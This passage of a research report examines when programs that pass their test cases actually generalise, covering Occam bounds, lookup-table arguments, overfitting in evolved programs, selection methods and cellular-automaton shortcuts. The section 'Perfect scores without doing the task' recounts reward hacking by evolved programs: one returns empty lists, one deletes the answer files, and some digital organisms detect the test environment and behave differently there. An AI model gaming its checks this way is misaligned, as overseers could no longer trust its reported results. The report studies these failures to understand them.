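The derivation of the bound uses only the number of candidate programs, so short programs get the guarantee because there are few of them. If someone listed 2^457 programs in advance, each a million bits long and full of special cases, the same bound would hold for that list. For this reason, Shalizi objects in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) to reading the bound as a proof that simple explanations tend to be true.

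### Short programs that are wrong

The bound doesn't guarantee that the shortest program to pass a set of cases is a general solver. Both `9 if a == 9 else 6` and `sorted([a, b, c])[1]` pass the instructor's seven tests, and the first is two characters shorter even though it can only return 9 or 6.

Random cases would soon expose the one-liner, but they may not expose a short program that fits their distribution. In the Gregorian calendar, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400:

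```
y % 4 == 0
y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)
```

The 10-character expression omits the exception, so it is right for every year from 1901 to 2099 but wrong for 1900 and 2100. On test cases drawn from those 199 years, neither it nor the 45-character general solver makes any errors, and choosing the shorter program means choosing the one that fails in 2100. Small size is therefore good evidence that a program doesn't store its answers, but poor evidence that it isn't fitted to the test distribution, since fitted programs are often short because they leave out rare cases.

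### Tables too large to exist

Philosophers have argued over a version of this question in which the task is conversation. In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagines a machine that passes by looking up its replies. Its programmers list every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine picks a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and returns the next sentence.

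The machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge might type, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. In this report's terms, the machine, like the complete table of medians, is a lookup program that is also a general solver, in this case for one-hour conversations.

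Block considers the objection that no such machine could be built. If there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, the list would contain 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the argument is against a claim about what intelligence *is*. Block also suggests that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, so that the list could fit in a space the size of a head.

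In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque (2009) challenges John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a book of instructions. Levesque replaces conversation with arithmetic, where it is easier to say what a lookup table would need. In his version, someone who can't add receives twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return their sum.

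One possible book lists the sum for every input. Each of the twenty numbers can take 10^10 values, so the book needs 10^200 entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100, though the usual estimate is nearer 10^80. A partial table would not help. A table with 10^20 entries, near the limit of what people could build when Levesque wrote, would have a one in 10^180 chance of containing a random list.

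Another book, the size of a pamphlet, contains a ten-by-ten table for adding single digits and four short procedures, which add a digit to a three-digit number, then a column of twenty digits, then all ten columns from right to left with carries. Levesque argues that a person who memorises this book has learned to add, and that any feasible way of getting the sums must likewise take the numbers apart and combine the results. The conclusion fails for just two ten-digit numbers, because a table of 10^20 sums is physically conceivable.

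The size and running time figures rule out a lookup table, but they don't show that every small program that passes the tests is a general solver. Suppose a program that adds twenty numbers of up to ten digits makes a mistake only when the digits in some column total 160 or more. It needs barely more space than a correct program and fails on about one random list in 73 million. It would fail on a list of twenty copies of 9,999,999,999, because the digits in each column total 180.

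*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) applies a physical limit on storage to Block's machine. It first uses random questions to test how much of the space of possible conversations the machine can handle. If the machine could handle only half of them, the chance of sensible replies in at least 75% of 100 random conversations would be about one in 500, and with 1,000 conversations about one in 10^27. The storage limit then rules out a lookup table because, while replies to a fixed set of questions take space proportional to the size of the set, replies for half of all possible conversations take space that grows exponentially with the conversations' length.

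Shieber assumes the universe can store 10^200 bits, which is generous, since a limit from gravitational physics gives about 10^120. English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are more than 10^200 possible conversations of about 670 characters, a length that takes less than a minute to speak. Even if the universe could store 10^1000 times as many bits as Shieber assumes, the possible conversations of about 800 words would outnumber them. The gravitational limit also answers Block's suggestion about infinitely divisible matter, because it holds however finely matter divides.

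Shieber grants that Block's machine is logically possible, and claims only to have answered Block's argument, not to have shown that passing the test proves intelligence. Block had already replied to one version of the size argument by saying that anyone who adds a limit on storage or search to the definition of intelligence has accepted that internal processes matter. Shieber answers that physics sets the limit, so a judge can infer it from a long enough test without looking inside the machine. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, disputes the example itself, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

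Shieber's argument can be used to judge programs only under two conditions. First, the questions must be unpredictable, because a judge who asks only what the programmers prepared for learns nothing about how the program handles other questions. Second, the program must work alone. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other. It stores nothing, but two intelligent people write its replies. Anything a program can consult while it runs, such as a file, a website or a person, therefore counts towards its size.

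### Running time

A small program can avoid storing answers by doing an enormous amount of computation. Block describes a machine that imitates a person by computing the paths of all the particles in the person's body. It needs no table of conversations, so the storage argument doesn't apply to it, although Block argues that it isn't intelligent either.

Time limits restrict brute-force programs, but they don't rule out lookup tables, since looking up an answer is quick. A tester can use both program size and running time as evidence by limiting the program's length and testing it on inputs much larger than the training cases, with a time limit that grows with input size.

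*Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (Rosin, 2019) describes MAKESPEARE, a system that searches for programs of at most 32 simple machine instructions. To get a fast sorting program, Rosin trained it on lists of up to 201 numbers, with a limit of 2n log₂ n loop repetitions for a list of n numbers. Several programs passed the training cases, but none passed all the larger tests, on lists of up to 100,001 numbers, within that limit.

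The simplest of these programs passed every test under a looser limit of n^(5/3) repetitions. It was comb sort, a known method that compares numbers a certain distance apart, swaps them if they are in the wrong order, and shortens the distance on each pass. Its 14 working instructions are too few to store the answers for lists of 100,001 numbers.

The program stops only when its time runs out. Rosin notes that comb sort takes time proportional to n² on some specially constructed lists, though random lists are unlikely to be like that. On a large enough list of this kind, the program would run out of time before it finished sorting. So even a very short program that passes tests 500 times larger than its training cases can depend on the distribution of its inputs, because they affect how long it takes.

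A program can also be too fast to be correct. Suppose a program is meant to sort 16 different numbers using only comparisons between pairs. Each comparison has two possible results, so 44 comparisons can distinguish at most 2^44 orderings, or about 17.6 trillion, but 16 numbers have about 20.9 trillion orderings. A program that never makes more than 44 comparisons must therefore fail on at least 3.3 trillion of them, whatever its test score.

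### Size and generality in evolved programs

Kenneth Kinnear's 1993 experiments with evolved sorting programs gave early evidence that shorter programs generalise better. *Experiments in Program Synthesis with Grammatical Evolution* (O'Neill, Nicolau and Agapitos, 2014) describes his method, which scored each program by how much disorder it left in a list. Adding a penalty for length produced programs that were shorter and better at sorting lists not used in training. David White reproduced the work in 2009, as Langdon notes in *Genetic Programming entries for Kenneth E Kinnear Jr*.

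O'Neill and colleagues evolved sorting programs of their own from five training lists. Once they provided an instruction for swapping two numbers and allowed one loop inside another, all 100 runs found a program that sorted the five lists. One of the programs does only this:

```
for i in range(len(x)):
    for j in range(len(x)):
        if x[j] > x[i]: swap(i, j)
```

The program sorts any list. The first round of the outer loop moves the largest number to the front, and each later round inserts one more number into its place among those before it. Five test cases would be weak evidence that an arbitrary program sorts correctly, but a program this short has little room for code that handles five particular lists separately.

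Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, tested the effect of shortening programs after evolution has finished. They took 899 evolved programs that had passed all their training cases, on 24 problems from Helmuth and Spector's benchmark. Their simplifier deletes a few random pieces of a program, runs the shorter version on the training cases, and keeps the change only if the error on every case is the same as before. It repeats this 10,000 times, which takes as much computation as ten generations of a search with 1,000 programs. They compared five variants, some of which could restore deleted pieces or replace instructions with ones that do nothing, and ran each variant 100 times on every program.

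Algebraic simplification, such as replacing x + 0 with x, doesn't change a program's output on any input, so it can't affect generalisation. This simplifier, however, preserves outputs only on the training cases. Given the instructor's seven tests, it could turn `median_trap` into `median_sort` by deleting the line that handles (−3, 40, 17), because no test uses that line.

Simplification can also remove code that a program needs. If someone repaired `median_strict` by adding a line for inputs with exactly two equal numbers, the simplifier could delete that line, because none of the seven tests contains such an input. Helmuth and Spector's training set has about 30 such inputs, and the simplifier would keep the line if deleting it changed the answer on any of them.

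Most programs shrank to half their size or less. The table counts all the simplified versions by whether the original program and the simplified one each passed every held-out case.

| Original program | Simplified version fails | Simplified version generalises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed held-out cases | 102,617 | 53,787 |
| Generalised | 3,735 | 289,265 |

About a third of the simplified versions of failing programs became general, while a little over 1.2% of the simplified versions of general programs broke. The share that generalised rose from 65% to 76% overall, and by as much as 25 percentage points on the median problem. Initially failing programs that shrank below a size of about 25 were much more likely to become general than those that stayed large. Helmuth and colleagues therefore recommend simplifying every program that their system evolves.

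The Occam bound is too weak to explain these results. If a program is a sequence of 25 instructions chosen from the 75 available for computing the median, passing 100 random training cases guarantees only that its error rate is below 67%. The evolved programs did far better, presumably because the benchmark problems have short solutions and the deleted pieces had often been added by chance during the search.

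Rosin found the same pattern in machine code. Averaged over 18 solved problems, 79.9% of all programs that passed the training cases also passed every test case. The figure was 84.3% for the final, simplified program of each run, and 100% for the shortest successful programs across all runs. On one of the 18 problems, however, the final programs generalised less often than the earlier ones.

There are also contrary findings. Among Helmuth and colleagues' five variants, the one that produced the smallest programs on average ranked last for generalisation, although the differences between variants were not statistically significant. That variant could delete brackets, which count towards size but may have nothing to do with overfitting. On a problem called Double Letters, simplifying one program that had generalised often broke it. With the same variant, only 37 of the program's 100 simplified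 versions still passed.

Helmuth and colleagues cite Rosca's *Generality Versus Size in Genetic Programming* (1996) as empirical support for the link between size and generalisation. They also cite work by Vanneschi, Castelli and Silva (2010) and by Silva, Dignum and Vanneschi (2012) in which the two do not always go together, and they suggest that the link depends on the kind of problem and on how the system represents programs. Their comparison of sizes combines all 24 problems, and several of the problems with the largest programs also had the worst generalisation. Part of the correlation may therefore exist because harder problems need longer programs and also produce more failures. The before-and-after comparison avoids this difficulty because it starts from the same programs.

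### Large neural networks

The size argument is much weaker for a large neural network. A network with seven billion adjustable numbers, stored at 16 bits each, occupies 112 billion bits. A benchmark of 1,000 questions, each 1,000 characters long including its answer, takes eight million bits, so the network could store it 14,000 times over. Language models have been found to recall some benchmark answers. For L = 112 billion, the Occam bound requires nearly eight trillion cases to guarantee an error rate below 1%.

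A network's file may be far larger than the rule the network applies. If someone can compress the file to a much smaller one that gives the same answers, using a method chosen before the test cases are drawn, the bound applies to the smaller size. Otherwise the file's size provides almost no evidence that the network computes its answers rather than looking them up.

Size becomes useful again when a tester can draw cases from a pool much larger than the network could store, as with Levesque's sums. The sum of twenty random ten-digit numbers contains about 36 bits of information, so 112 billion bits could hold about three billion sums, even if storing the inputs took no space. The chance that a fresh random list is among three billion stored ones is about 3 in 10^191. If the network works alone and gives the right sum for even one such list, it has almost certainly computed the sum.

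The tester can run fewer cases than the network could store, as long as they are drawn unpredictably, after training has ended, from a pool too large for the network to store. This is easy for arithmetic and sorting, where a short program can produce new inputs and their answers. It is much harder for a benchmark of questions written by people, because the pool may contain only the thousand questions in the test.

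## How evolved programs come to hard-code their training cases

A short program has little room to store answers, but evolutionary searches usually allow programs much longer than the task requires. Helmuth and Spector capped programs at 200 to 1,000 instructions, depending on the problem. For the 22 problems their system solved, the shortest solutions had 4 to 52 instructions. The spare room can hold code for individual training cases, and selection often favours programs that use it this way.

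### Why special cases raise fitness

In Compare String Lengths, one of the benchmark's problems, a program receives three strings and must return True if each is longer than the one before, and False otherwise. If the lengths are p, q and r, the general solution is `p < q and q < r`. Because there are only two possible answers, each case can only be scored as right or wrong.

Suppose there are twelve training cases, two for each order in which three different lengths can come:

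```
True:   (2,5,9) (4,7,8)
False:  (3,9,6) (1,8,5) (6,2,7) (5,3,8) (4,6,1)
        (7,9,3) (8,1,4) (9,2,6) (9,5,2) (7,4,3)
```

A program that always returns False gets ten of the twelve right. If a mutation adds a branch that returns True when p is 2, the program also gets (2, 5, 9) right. It loses nothing, because p is not 2 in any other case. A later mutation can deal with (4, 7, 8) in the same way:

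```
def increasing(p, q, r):
    if p == 2: return True
    if q == 7: return True
    return False
```

This program has a perfect training score. The benchmark's strings have up to 49 characters, so there are 50³ = 125,000 possible combinations of lengths. The table shows how many each program gets right.

| Program returns True when | Training cases passed (of 12) | Right on all combinations of lengths |
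| --- | --- | --- |
| never | 10 | 84.3% |
| `p == 2` | 11 | 84.0% |
| `p == 2 or q == 7` | 12 | 82.5% |
| `p < q` | 8 | 66.7% |
| `p < q and q < r` | 12 | 100% |

Each special case raised the training score but lowered accuracy on the whole input space, where the program with two special cases is less accurate than the one that always returns False.

The comparisons `p < q` and `q < r` are the two halves of the general solution, but each scores only 8 on its own. Crossover could join them into a general solver, but only if both stay in the population long enough. Selection by total score tends to remove them because a program that always returns False scores higher. A single mutation could also insert the whole condition, but that is much less likely than inserting one test against a constant.

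Special-casing takes more instructions when there are more training cases, but it remains possible. If 100 cases had evenly drawn lengths, the answer would be True for about 16 of them. At roughly five instructions per branch, a separate branch for each of those 16 would take about 80 instructions, which is under even the lowest of Helmuth and Spector's size limits.

In *Iterative Genetic Improvement*, Yuan and Banzhaf (2022) describe the space of programs as rugged and full of plateaus. On a plateau, many small changes to a program do not change its score, so the score cannot guide the search. Helmuth and Spector suggest that the score is misleading on some of their seven unsolved problems, because improving it does not lead towards a correct program.

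A branch in an evolved program may be part of the intended rule or a special case, and the training cases may not settle which. Yuan and Banzhaf illustrate program synthesis with four examples, in which the inputs (3, 3), (2, 5), (8, 1) and (6, 6) give 0, 7, 9 and 0. Their program returns 0 if the two inputs are equal and their sum otherwise. The same examples also fit exclusive or, which compares two numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever their digits differ. The branch for equal inputs is part of the specification if the user wanted the first rule, but it is a patch if the user wanted exclusive or, in which case the program is wrong on (3, 1), where it returns 4 instead of 2.

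### Programs that passed training and failed held-out cases

Helmuth and Spector ran their system, PushGP, 100 times on each of the 29 problems with each of three selection methods. Most problems had 100 to 200 training cases and about ten times as many held-out cases. With lexicase selection (explained below), on ten problems at least ten of the 100 runs passed every training case but failed on held-out ones. The shares in the table are calculated from their counts, some of which they give only as a minimum or a range.

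| Problem | Scoring of each case | Runs that passed both sets | Runs that passed only training | Share that generalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Super Anagrams | right or wrong | 0 | 14 | 0% |
| Small Or Large | graded | 5 | 20 or more | at most 20% |
| Compare String Lengths | right or wrong | 7 | 20 or more | at most 26% |
| Digits | graded | 7 | 10 to 20 | 26–41% |
| Last Index of Zero | graded | 21 | 20 or more | at most 51% |
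| Median | right or wrong | 45 | 20 or more | at most 69% |
| Negative To Zero | graded | 45 | 20 or more | at most 69% |
| String Lengths Backwards | graded | 66 | 10 to 20 | 77–87% |
| Mirror Image | right or wrong | 78 | 10 to 20 | 80–89% |
| Smallest | right or wrong | 81 | 10 to 19 | 81–89% |

In the Super Anagrams problem, a program must determine whether a string y contains every letter of a string x, with at least as many copies of each. All 14 programs that passed the 200 training cases failed some of the 2,000 held-out cases.

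These failures show that the programs overfit, but not how. A program for Super Anagrams might contain many special cases. Or it might check that each letter of x occurs somewhere in y without counting copies, which would give the wrong answer when x is "aab" and y is "abcd" but the right answer for most pairs of random strings.

Only five of the 29 problems scored each case as simply right or wrong, and all five are in the table. Helmuth and Spector conclude that general programs are hard to evolve from correctness alone, and suggest giving such problems a more informative error function. With a graded score, a program can get credit for coming closer to the correct output. For printed text, Helmuth and Spector usually counted the single-character changes needed to turn the program's output into the correct text.

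There is some direct evidence that scoring programs on more kinds of error helps a search find solutions. The X-Word Lines problem requires a program to print a text with a given number of words per line. PushGP found no solutions when it scored programs only by the number of character changes needed to correct their output. It began to find them when the score also included errors in the number of line breaks and in the number of words per line. This result doesn't show whether programs that pass the training cases generalise.

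The answers to all five problems are also easy to guess. Three of the problems have True or False answers. In the other two, Median and Smallest, the answer is always one of three or four inputs, so a program that returns any one of them is often right. Small Or Large has a graded score, but only three possible outputs ("small", "large" or nothing), and it generalised about as badly as Compare String Lengths. When few outputs are possible, one default answer covers many cases and the rest are easy to special-case. The results don't show whether this explanation or Helmuth and Spector's is right, and both may be.

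### Lexicase selection

Tournament selection compares programs by their total error, while lexicase selection keeps the cases separate. *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis*, a 2024 study, describes how it chooses one parent:

1. Put the training cases in random order.
2. Keep only the programs that do best on the first case.
3. Among those, keep only the ones that do best on the next case, and continue down the list.
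4. Stop when one program is left. If several remain after the last case, pick one of them at random.

The system shuffles the cases again for every parent, so different parents are good at different things.

Suppose the population for Compare String Lengths consists of three programs: one that always returns False, one that tests `p == 2`, and one that tests `p < q`. In a tournament among all three, `p == 2` always wins because it gets the most cases right, 11. Lexicase selection picks `p < q` as the parent whenever the case (4, 7, 8), which only `p < q` gets right, comes before all four of the cases it gets wrong. That happens one time in five. Since `p < q` is half of the general solution, that half has a good chance of surviving until crossover or mutation supplies the other.

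In Helmuth and Spector's experiments, lexicase selection solved 22 of the 29 problems in at least one run out of 100. Tournaments of seven programs solved 13, as did implicit fitness sharing, which runs tournaments but gives more credit for cases that few programs solve. Lexicase selection was significantly better than both alternatives on eight problems, and implicit fitness sharing was significantly better on one, Smallest. On the Median problem, lexicase selection produced 45 general solvers, implicit fitness sharing 43 and tournaments 7.

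The same mechanism also protects special cases. If only one program in the population gets a certain case right, it becomes the parent every time that case comes first, however many other cases it fails. With 100 training cases and 1,000 selections per generation, that happens about ten times a generation. This holds whether the program solved the case with a useful piece of an algorithm or with a branch that tests for a constant.

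### Selection and generalisation

Lexicase selection is the only method for which Helmuth and Spector counted the runs that passed only the training cases, so their experiment can't show whether tournaments overfit less. Sobania (2021) compared overfitting across selection methods in *On the Generalizability of Programs Synthesized by Grammar-Guided Genetic Programming*. Grammar-guided genetic programming builds programs from the rules of a grammar, which lets it evolve ordinary Python. Sobania used seven problems from the 2015 benchmark, with 3,000 programs in each of 100 generations, and tried lexicase selection, tournaments, and proportionate selection, where a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness.

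On problems with few possible outputs, especially True or False, lexicase selection overfitted the training cases and its programs generalised poorly. For one such problem, Sobania found that programs from lexicase selection had more lines and used more control structures, such as branches and loops, than those from the other two methods. Accumulated special cases would explain this, although programs can be long for other reasons. Continuing the search after its first success and then choosing the smallest program that passed improved generalisation, which is consistent with the evidence on program size.

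Sobania, Schweim and Rothlauf (2021), in *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms*, explain why tournament selection on a program's total score might protect against overfitting. It ignores which cases the program solved, so the search has more difficulty fitting individual cases. But in the 54 papers they surveyed, lexicase selection, which considers cases one at a time, had the best average success rates. A method whose runs pass the training cases much more often can produce more general programs in total, even if a smaller share of its passing programs are general.

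Those average success rates are probably somewhat too high, because the survey includes some papers that measured success only on training cases and others that didn't report whether they used training or held-out cases.

Newer work uses down-sampling, which scores each generation on a random subset of the training cases. If the subset is a tenth of the cases, a branch that fixes one case helps its program in only about one generation in ten. In the other generations, a mutation can delete the branch without lowering the program's score, so down-sampling should make such branches less likely to persist.

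Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025), in *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, tested down-sampling on symbolic regression, the task of fitting a formula to data. They evolved 500 programs for 2,000 generations on three artificial and four real data sets. Their version of lexicase selection keeps every program whose error on a case is close to the lowest, since exact ties are rare when errors are decimal numbers.

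In most settings, down-sampling narrowed the gap between training and test error, even though it scored programs on only a tenth as many cases. Tournament selection gained the most. With down-sampling, it performed about as well as lexicase selection and took around 40% less time. But one of the artificial problems came in four sizes, and on the smallest, with five input variables that all mattered, both methods did better without down-sampling.

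Geiger and colleagues conclude that tournament selection may be sufficient for symbolic regression. They don't extend this to program synthesis, citing evidence that lexicase selection still does better there when both methods use down-sampling. They also cite program synthesis studies in which adding down-sampling to lexicase selection reduced overfitting little or not at all. *Program Synthesis with Genetic Programming* (Sobania and Rothlauf, 2022), however, reports that on three benchmark problems, lexicase selection with small batches of cases did as well as or better than the standard method on held-out cases, and its programs often generalised better.

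The selection method affects both training success and generalisation, and it can improve one while worsening the other. For program synthesis I would still choose lexicase selection, because it finds more programs that pass held-out cases, but I would trust a perfect training score from it less when the task has only two or three possible answers.

### Agreement among programs that pass

More training cases usually improve generalisation, but someone has to supply the correct output for each one. Sobania, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *MTGP*, give this requirement as a reason why genetic programming is not yet practical for everyday software development. Sobania and Rothlauf (2021), in *A generalizability measure for program synthesis with genetic programming*, propose a way to estimate generalisation without any new correct outputs.

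Sobania and Rothlauf's method continues the search after its first success and collects many different programs that all pass the training cases. It then runs them on random new inputs and groups the programs that give identical outputs on every input. The estimate of generalisation is the largest group's share of all the collected programs. If seven out of ten programs agree on every new input, the estimate is 70%. Sobania and Rothlauf report that it predicted generalisation accurately on several standard problems.

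The method works because general solvers must all give the same outputs, while programs with special cases tend to give different ones. For Compare String Lengths, `p == 2 or q == 7` and `r == 9 or q == 7` both pass all twelve training cases but give different outputs for (2, 1, 1).

Agreement can still mislead if the programs share a mistake. If every program in the collection treats all years divisible by 4 as leap years, the programs agree on every year but are all wrong about 2100.

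### The 2021 benchmark and language models

PSB2, the successor to the 2015 benchmark, has 25 harder problems from coding websites and programming courses. It recommends 200 training cases, including hand-chosen edge cases, and 2,000 held-out cases. Only one problem has a True or False answer, because the designers had seen programs for such problems generalise badly.

In the first trials, which used lexicase selection and 100 runs per problem, PushGP solved 13 of the 25 problems. Overfitting was much less common than in 2015. On eight problems, every program that passed the training cases also passed the held-out ones, though some of these problems had only one or two such programs. The proportion of passing programs that generalised was 86% for Middle Character, which asks for the middle of a string, 74% for Twitter, which checks the length of a message, and 67% for finding the greatest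 common divisor of two numbers. On Bouncing Balls, two programs passed the training cases and neither generalised.

The improvement has several possible causes. PSB2 has fewer problems with guessable answers and more training cases for most problems, and the experimenters simplified each program before testing it on held-out cases. On most of these problems, the hardest part was finding any program that passed the training cases.

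Language models usually start from a description of the task. In *Choose Your Programming Copilot* (Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf, 2021), GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, received each problem's description and could make several suggestions. It solved 24 of the 29 problems in the 2015 benchmark and 15 of the 25 in PSB2. Genetic programming's best totals were 25 and 17, but these included every problem solved by at least one run in any published study.

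Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, made a more even comparison on PSB2 by also giving GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, only examples. They ran PushGP and each version of the prompt 100 times per problem. The table shows how many of the 25 problems each solved at least once, counting only programs that passed both the training and the held-out cases.

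| System and information | 200 training cases | 50 training cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PushGP, examples | 17 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, examples | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, description | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-4o, description and examples | 18 | 18 |

With 200 training cases, PushGP and GPT-4o (given both kinds of information) solved 23 of the 25 problems between them. Stronger language models have since appeared, so GPT-4o's failures are weak evidence about what current models can do.

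In the Fuel Cost problem, a program must divide each number in a list by 3, round down, subtract 2 and add up the results. GPT-4o solved it in 2 of 100 attempts from 200 examples and in all 100 from the description. It solved the greatest common divisor problem in 95 of 100 attempts from examples alone, compared with 14 of 100 for PushGP. Hernandez and colleagues note that in an earlier study GPT-4o did best on problems that are common online. A model that has seen many programs for the greatest common divisor only has to identify the task, and the program it recalls can still be general.

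GPT-4o wrote each program in a single attempt, without using a score to revise it. Its programs could still fit the examples and fail on other inputs, but no selection process was adding branches to raise their scores. Such a process exists when a language model can run the tests and try again.

### Perfect scores without doing the task

Special-casing exploits the limited number of training cases. A search can also exploit a mistake in how the fitness function scores an output, and then the program may not need to do anything resembling the task. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected researchers' first-hand accounts of such failures in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They chose the most striking of 90 submissions, so the collection shows that these failures happen but not how often they do.

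Two of the accounts concern GenProg, which uses genetic programming to repair faulty programs. In one, researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so the program passed every test.

Held-out cases would not have exposed this program, because it passes any new case under the same checking rule. The rule was incomplete because it checked only that the output was in order, and a sorted list must also contain the same numbers as the input. A test that checked both would have rejected the empty list.

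In the other account, the fitness function compared each program's output with a correct answer stored in a file. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were still plainly broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave full marks when it found no file, so every other program in the population got a perfect score too.

A third account is closer to hard-coding. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. To keep them from evolving to copy themselves faster, he measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and organisms had evolved that stopped copying when they received them, so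 they passed the test but copied quickly everywhere else.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but copying rates still rose. The organisms could speed up their copying by performing certain tasks, and some now performed them only part of the time, depending on the random inputs. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing, as the experiment ran, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

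## Programs that work only on the distribution they were tested on

Held-out cases usually reveal a branch written for one training case, since it seldom helps with a new one, but not a rule that is right on nearly every case from the distribution that supplied both the training and held-out cases. For example, the leap-year rule `y % 4 == 0` passes every held-out case from the years 1901 to 2099, and only a year outside that range can show that it is wrong.

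A search often finds a rule like this before it finds a general solver, because the rule is simpler and scores nearly as well. Experiments from the 1990s show in detail how this happens.

### Classifying rows of 0s and 1s

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all change at the same time according to one fixed rule. Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das (1996), in *Evolving Cellular Automata with Genetic Algorithms*, used 149 cells joined in a circle. Each cell is 0 or 1, and its next state depends on itself and the three cells on each side. Seven cells can form 2⁷ = 128 patterns, so a rule is a list of 128 bits, each giving the next state for one pattern, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules.

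The task, called density classification, is to decide whether the row starts with more 1s than 0s. If it does, every cell should end up as 1, and otherwise every cell should end up as 0. The automaton has about 300 steps to reach that state.

An ordinary program would count the 1s, but a cellular automaton has nowhere to store a count, and information travels at most three cells per step. The obvious rule sets each cell to the majority state among the seven cells it depends on. It fails because the row soon settles into solid blocks that never change. A cell at the edge of a block of 1s has three neighbours in state 1 and three in state 0, so its own 1 makes the majority and it stays 1. This rule got none of 10,000 random rows right.

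Mitchell and colleagues searched for better rules with a genetic algorithm, an evolutionary search over strings of bits. Each generation had 100 rules. A rule's fitness was the fraction of 100 starting rows it classified correctly. They spread these rows evenly over densities, so rows with 10% 1s were about as common as rows with 50% or 90%. The 20 best rules passed unchanged to the next generation, and crossover and mutation produced the other 80.

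The experimenters also drew 100 new rows for every generation. A rule that survived for 20 generations had run on about 2,000 different rows, which is a much stricter check than one held-out set of 100. Most of the 300 runs still produced a shortcut. About half the runs ended with rules that turn the whole row to 0 unless it contains a large enough block of adjacent 1s, in which case the block expands until it fills the row. Most of the other runs ended with the same strategy with 0s and 1s swapped. One rule that expanded blocks of seven or more 1s had a fitness of about 0.9.

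The shortcut works because rows with many 1s usually contain such a block and rows with few 1s usually don't. If each of the 149 cells is independently 1 with a given probability, the chance of at least one block of seven or more 1s is as follows.

| Probability that a cell is 1 | Chance of a block of seven or more 1s |
| --- | --- |
| 30% | 2% |
| 40% | 14% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 60% | 84% |
| 70% | 99% |

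A rule that only checked for this block would be right on about 92% of rows spread evenly over densities, because most of those rows are far from an even split.

After the search, the experimenters tested the rules on 10,000 unbiased rows, in which each cell is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At length 149, about 19 in 20 of these rows contain between 63 and 86 ones, so the block does not reliably indicate the majority. They also tested the rules on longer rows. The table gives the fraction of rows classified correctly, including results from *A Genetic Algorithm Discovers Particle-Based Computation in Cellular Automata*, by Das, Mitchell and Crutchfield.

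| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block-expanding | 0.652 | 0.515 | 0.503 |
| Signalling, run 1 | 0.697 | 0.580 | 0.522 |
| Signalling, run 2 | 0.742 | 0.718 | 0.701 |
| Signalling, run 3 | 0.769 | 0.725 | 0.714 |
| Designed by hand in 1978 | 0.816 | 0.766 | 0.757 |

All four evolved rules had a fitness between 0.9 and 1.0, depending on the sample of rows, so their training scores barely distinguished them.

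The block-expanding rule gets worse on longer rows because they have more places where seven 1s can occur together by chance. About 45% of unbiased rows contain such a block at 149 cells, 91% at 599 and 98% at 999. At 999 cells, the rule therefore turns nearly every row to 1s, which is right half the time. The search had tuned the block size to rows of 149 cells.

The seven runs that found something better produced the signalling rules. The best of these rules first forms solid regions, as the majority rule does. A checkerboard pattern then grows in both directions from each boundary that has 0s on its left and 1s on its right. The pattern crosses the smaller region first, and that region disappears. The rule thus compares the sizes of neighbouring regions over longer and longer distances, and this method doesn't depend on the length of the row.

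Even this rule is wrong on 23% of unbiased rows at length 149, and theorists have argued that no rule of this kind can be right at every length. Unbiased rows are hard for any rule, so a score of 0.652 would not by itself show that the block-expanding rule uses a shortcut. The better evidence is that it does no better than guessing on longer rows, while some other rules do. The signalling rule from run 1 beats the block-expanding rule at 149 cells but is nearly as bad at 999, so testing it on unbiased rows without also making them longer would have made it look better than it is.

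### Easy cases can start a search

Mitchell and colleagues tried training on unbiased rows, an obvious remedy, but the search very rarely found a rule with high fitness.

The run that produced the best rule suggests why. According to Das and colleagues, the best rules in the first seven generations turned almost every row to the same digit, which is right half the time. In generation 8, crossover produced a rule that turned a row to 1s unless it started with almost no 1s, and fitness rose to about 0.61. Fitness could rise because the sample included such rows. Unbiased rows of 149 cells practically never have so few 1s, so the new rule would have scored 0.5 on them, like the earlier rules, and selection would not have favoured it.

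The easy rows that got the search started also allowed the shortcut, and they became a hindrance once most of the rules in the population classified them correctly. Mitchell and colleagues were exploring a version in which the sample of rows also evolves, which could make the cases harder as the rules improve.

### The Neural GPU

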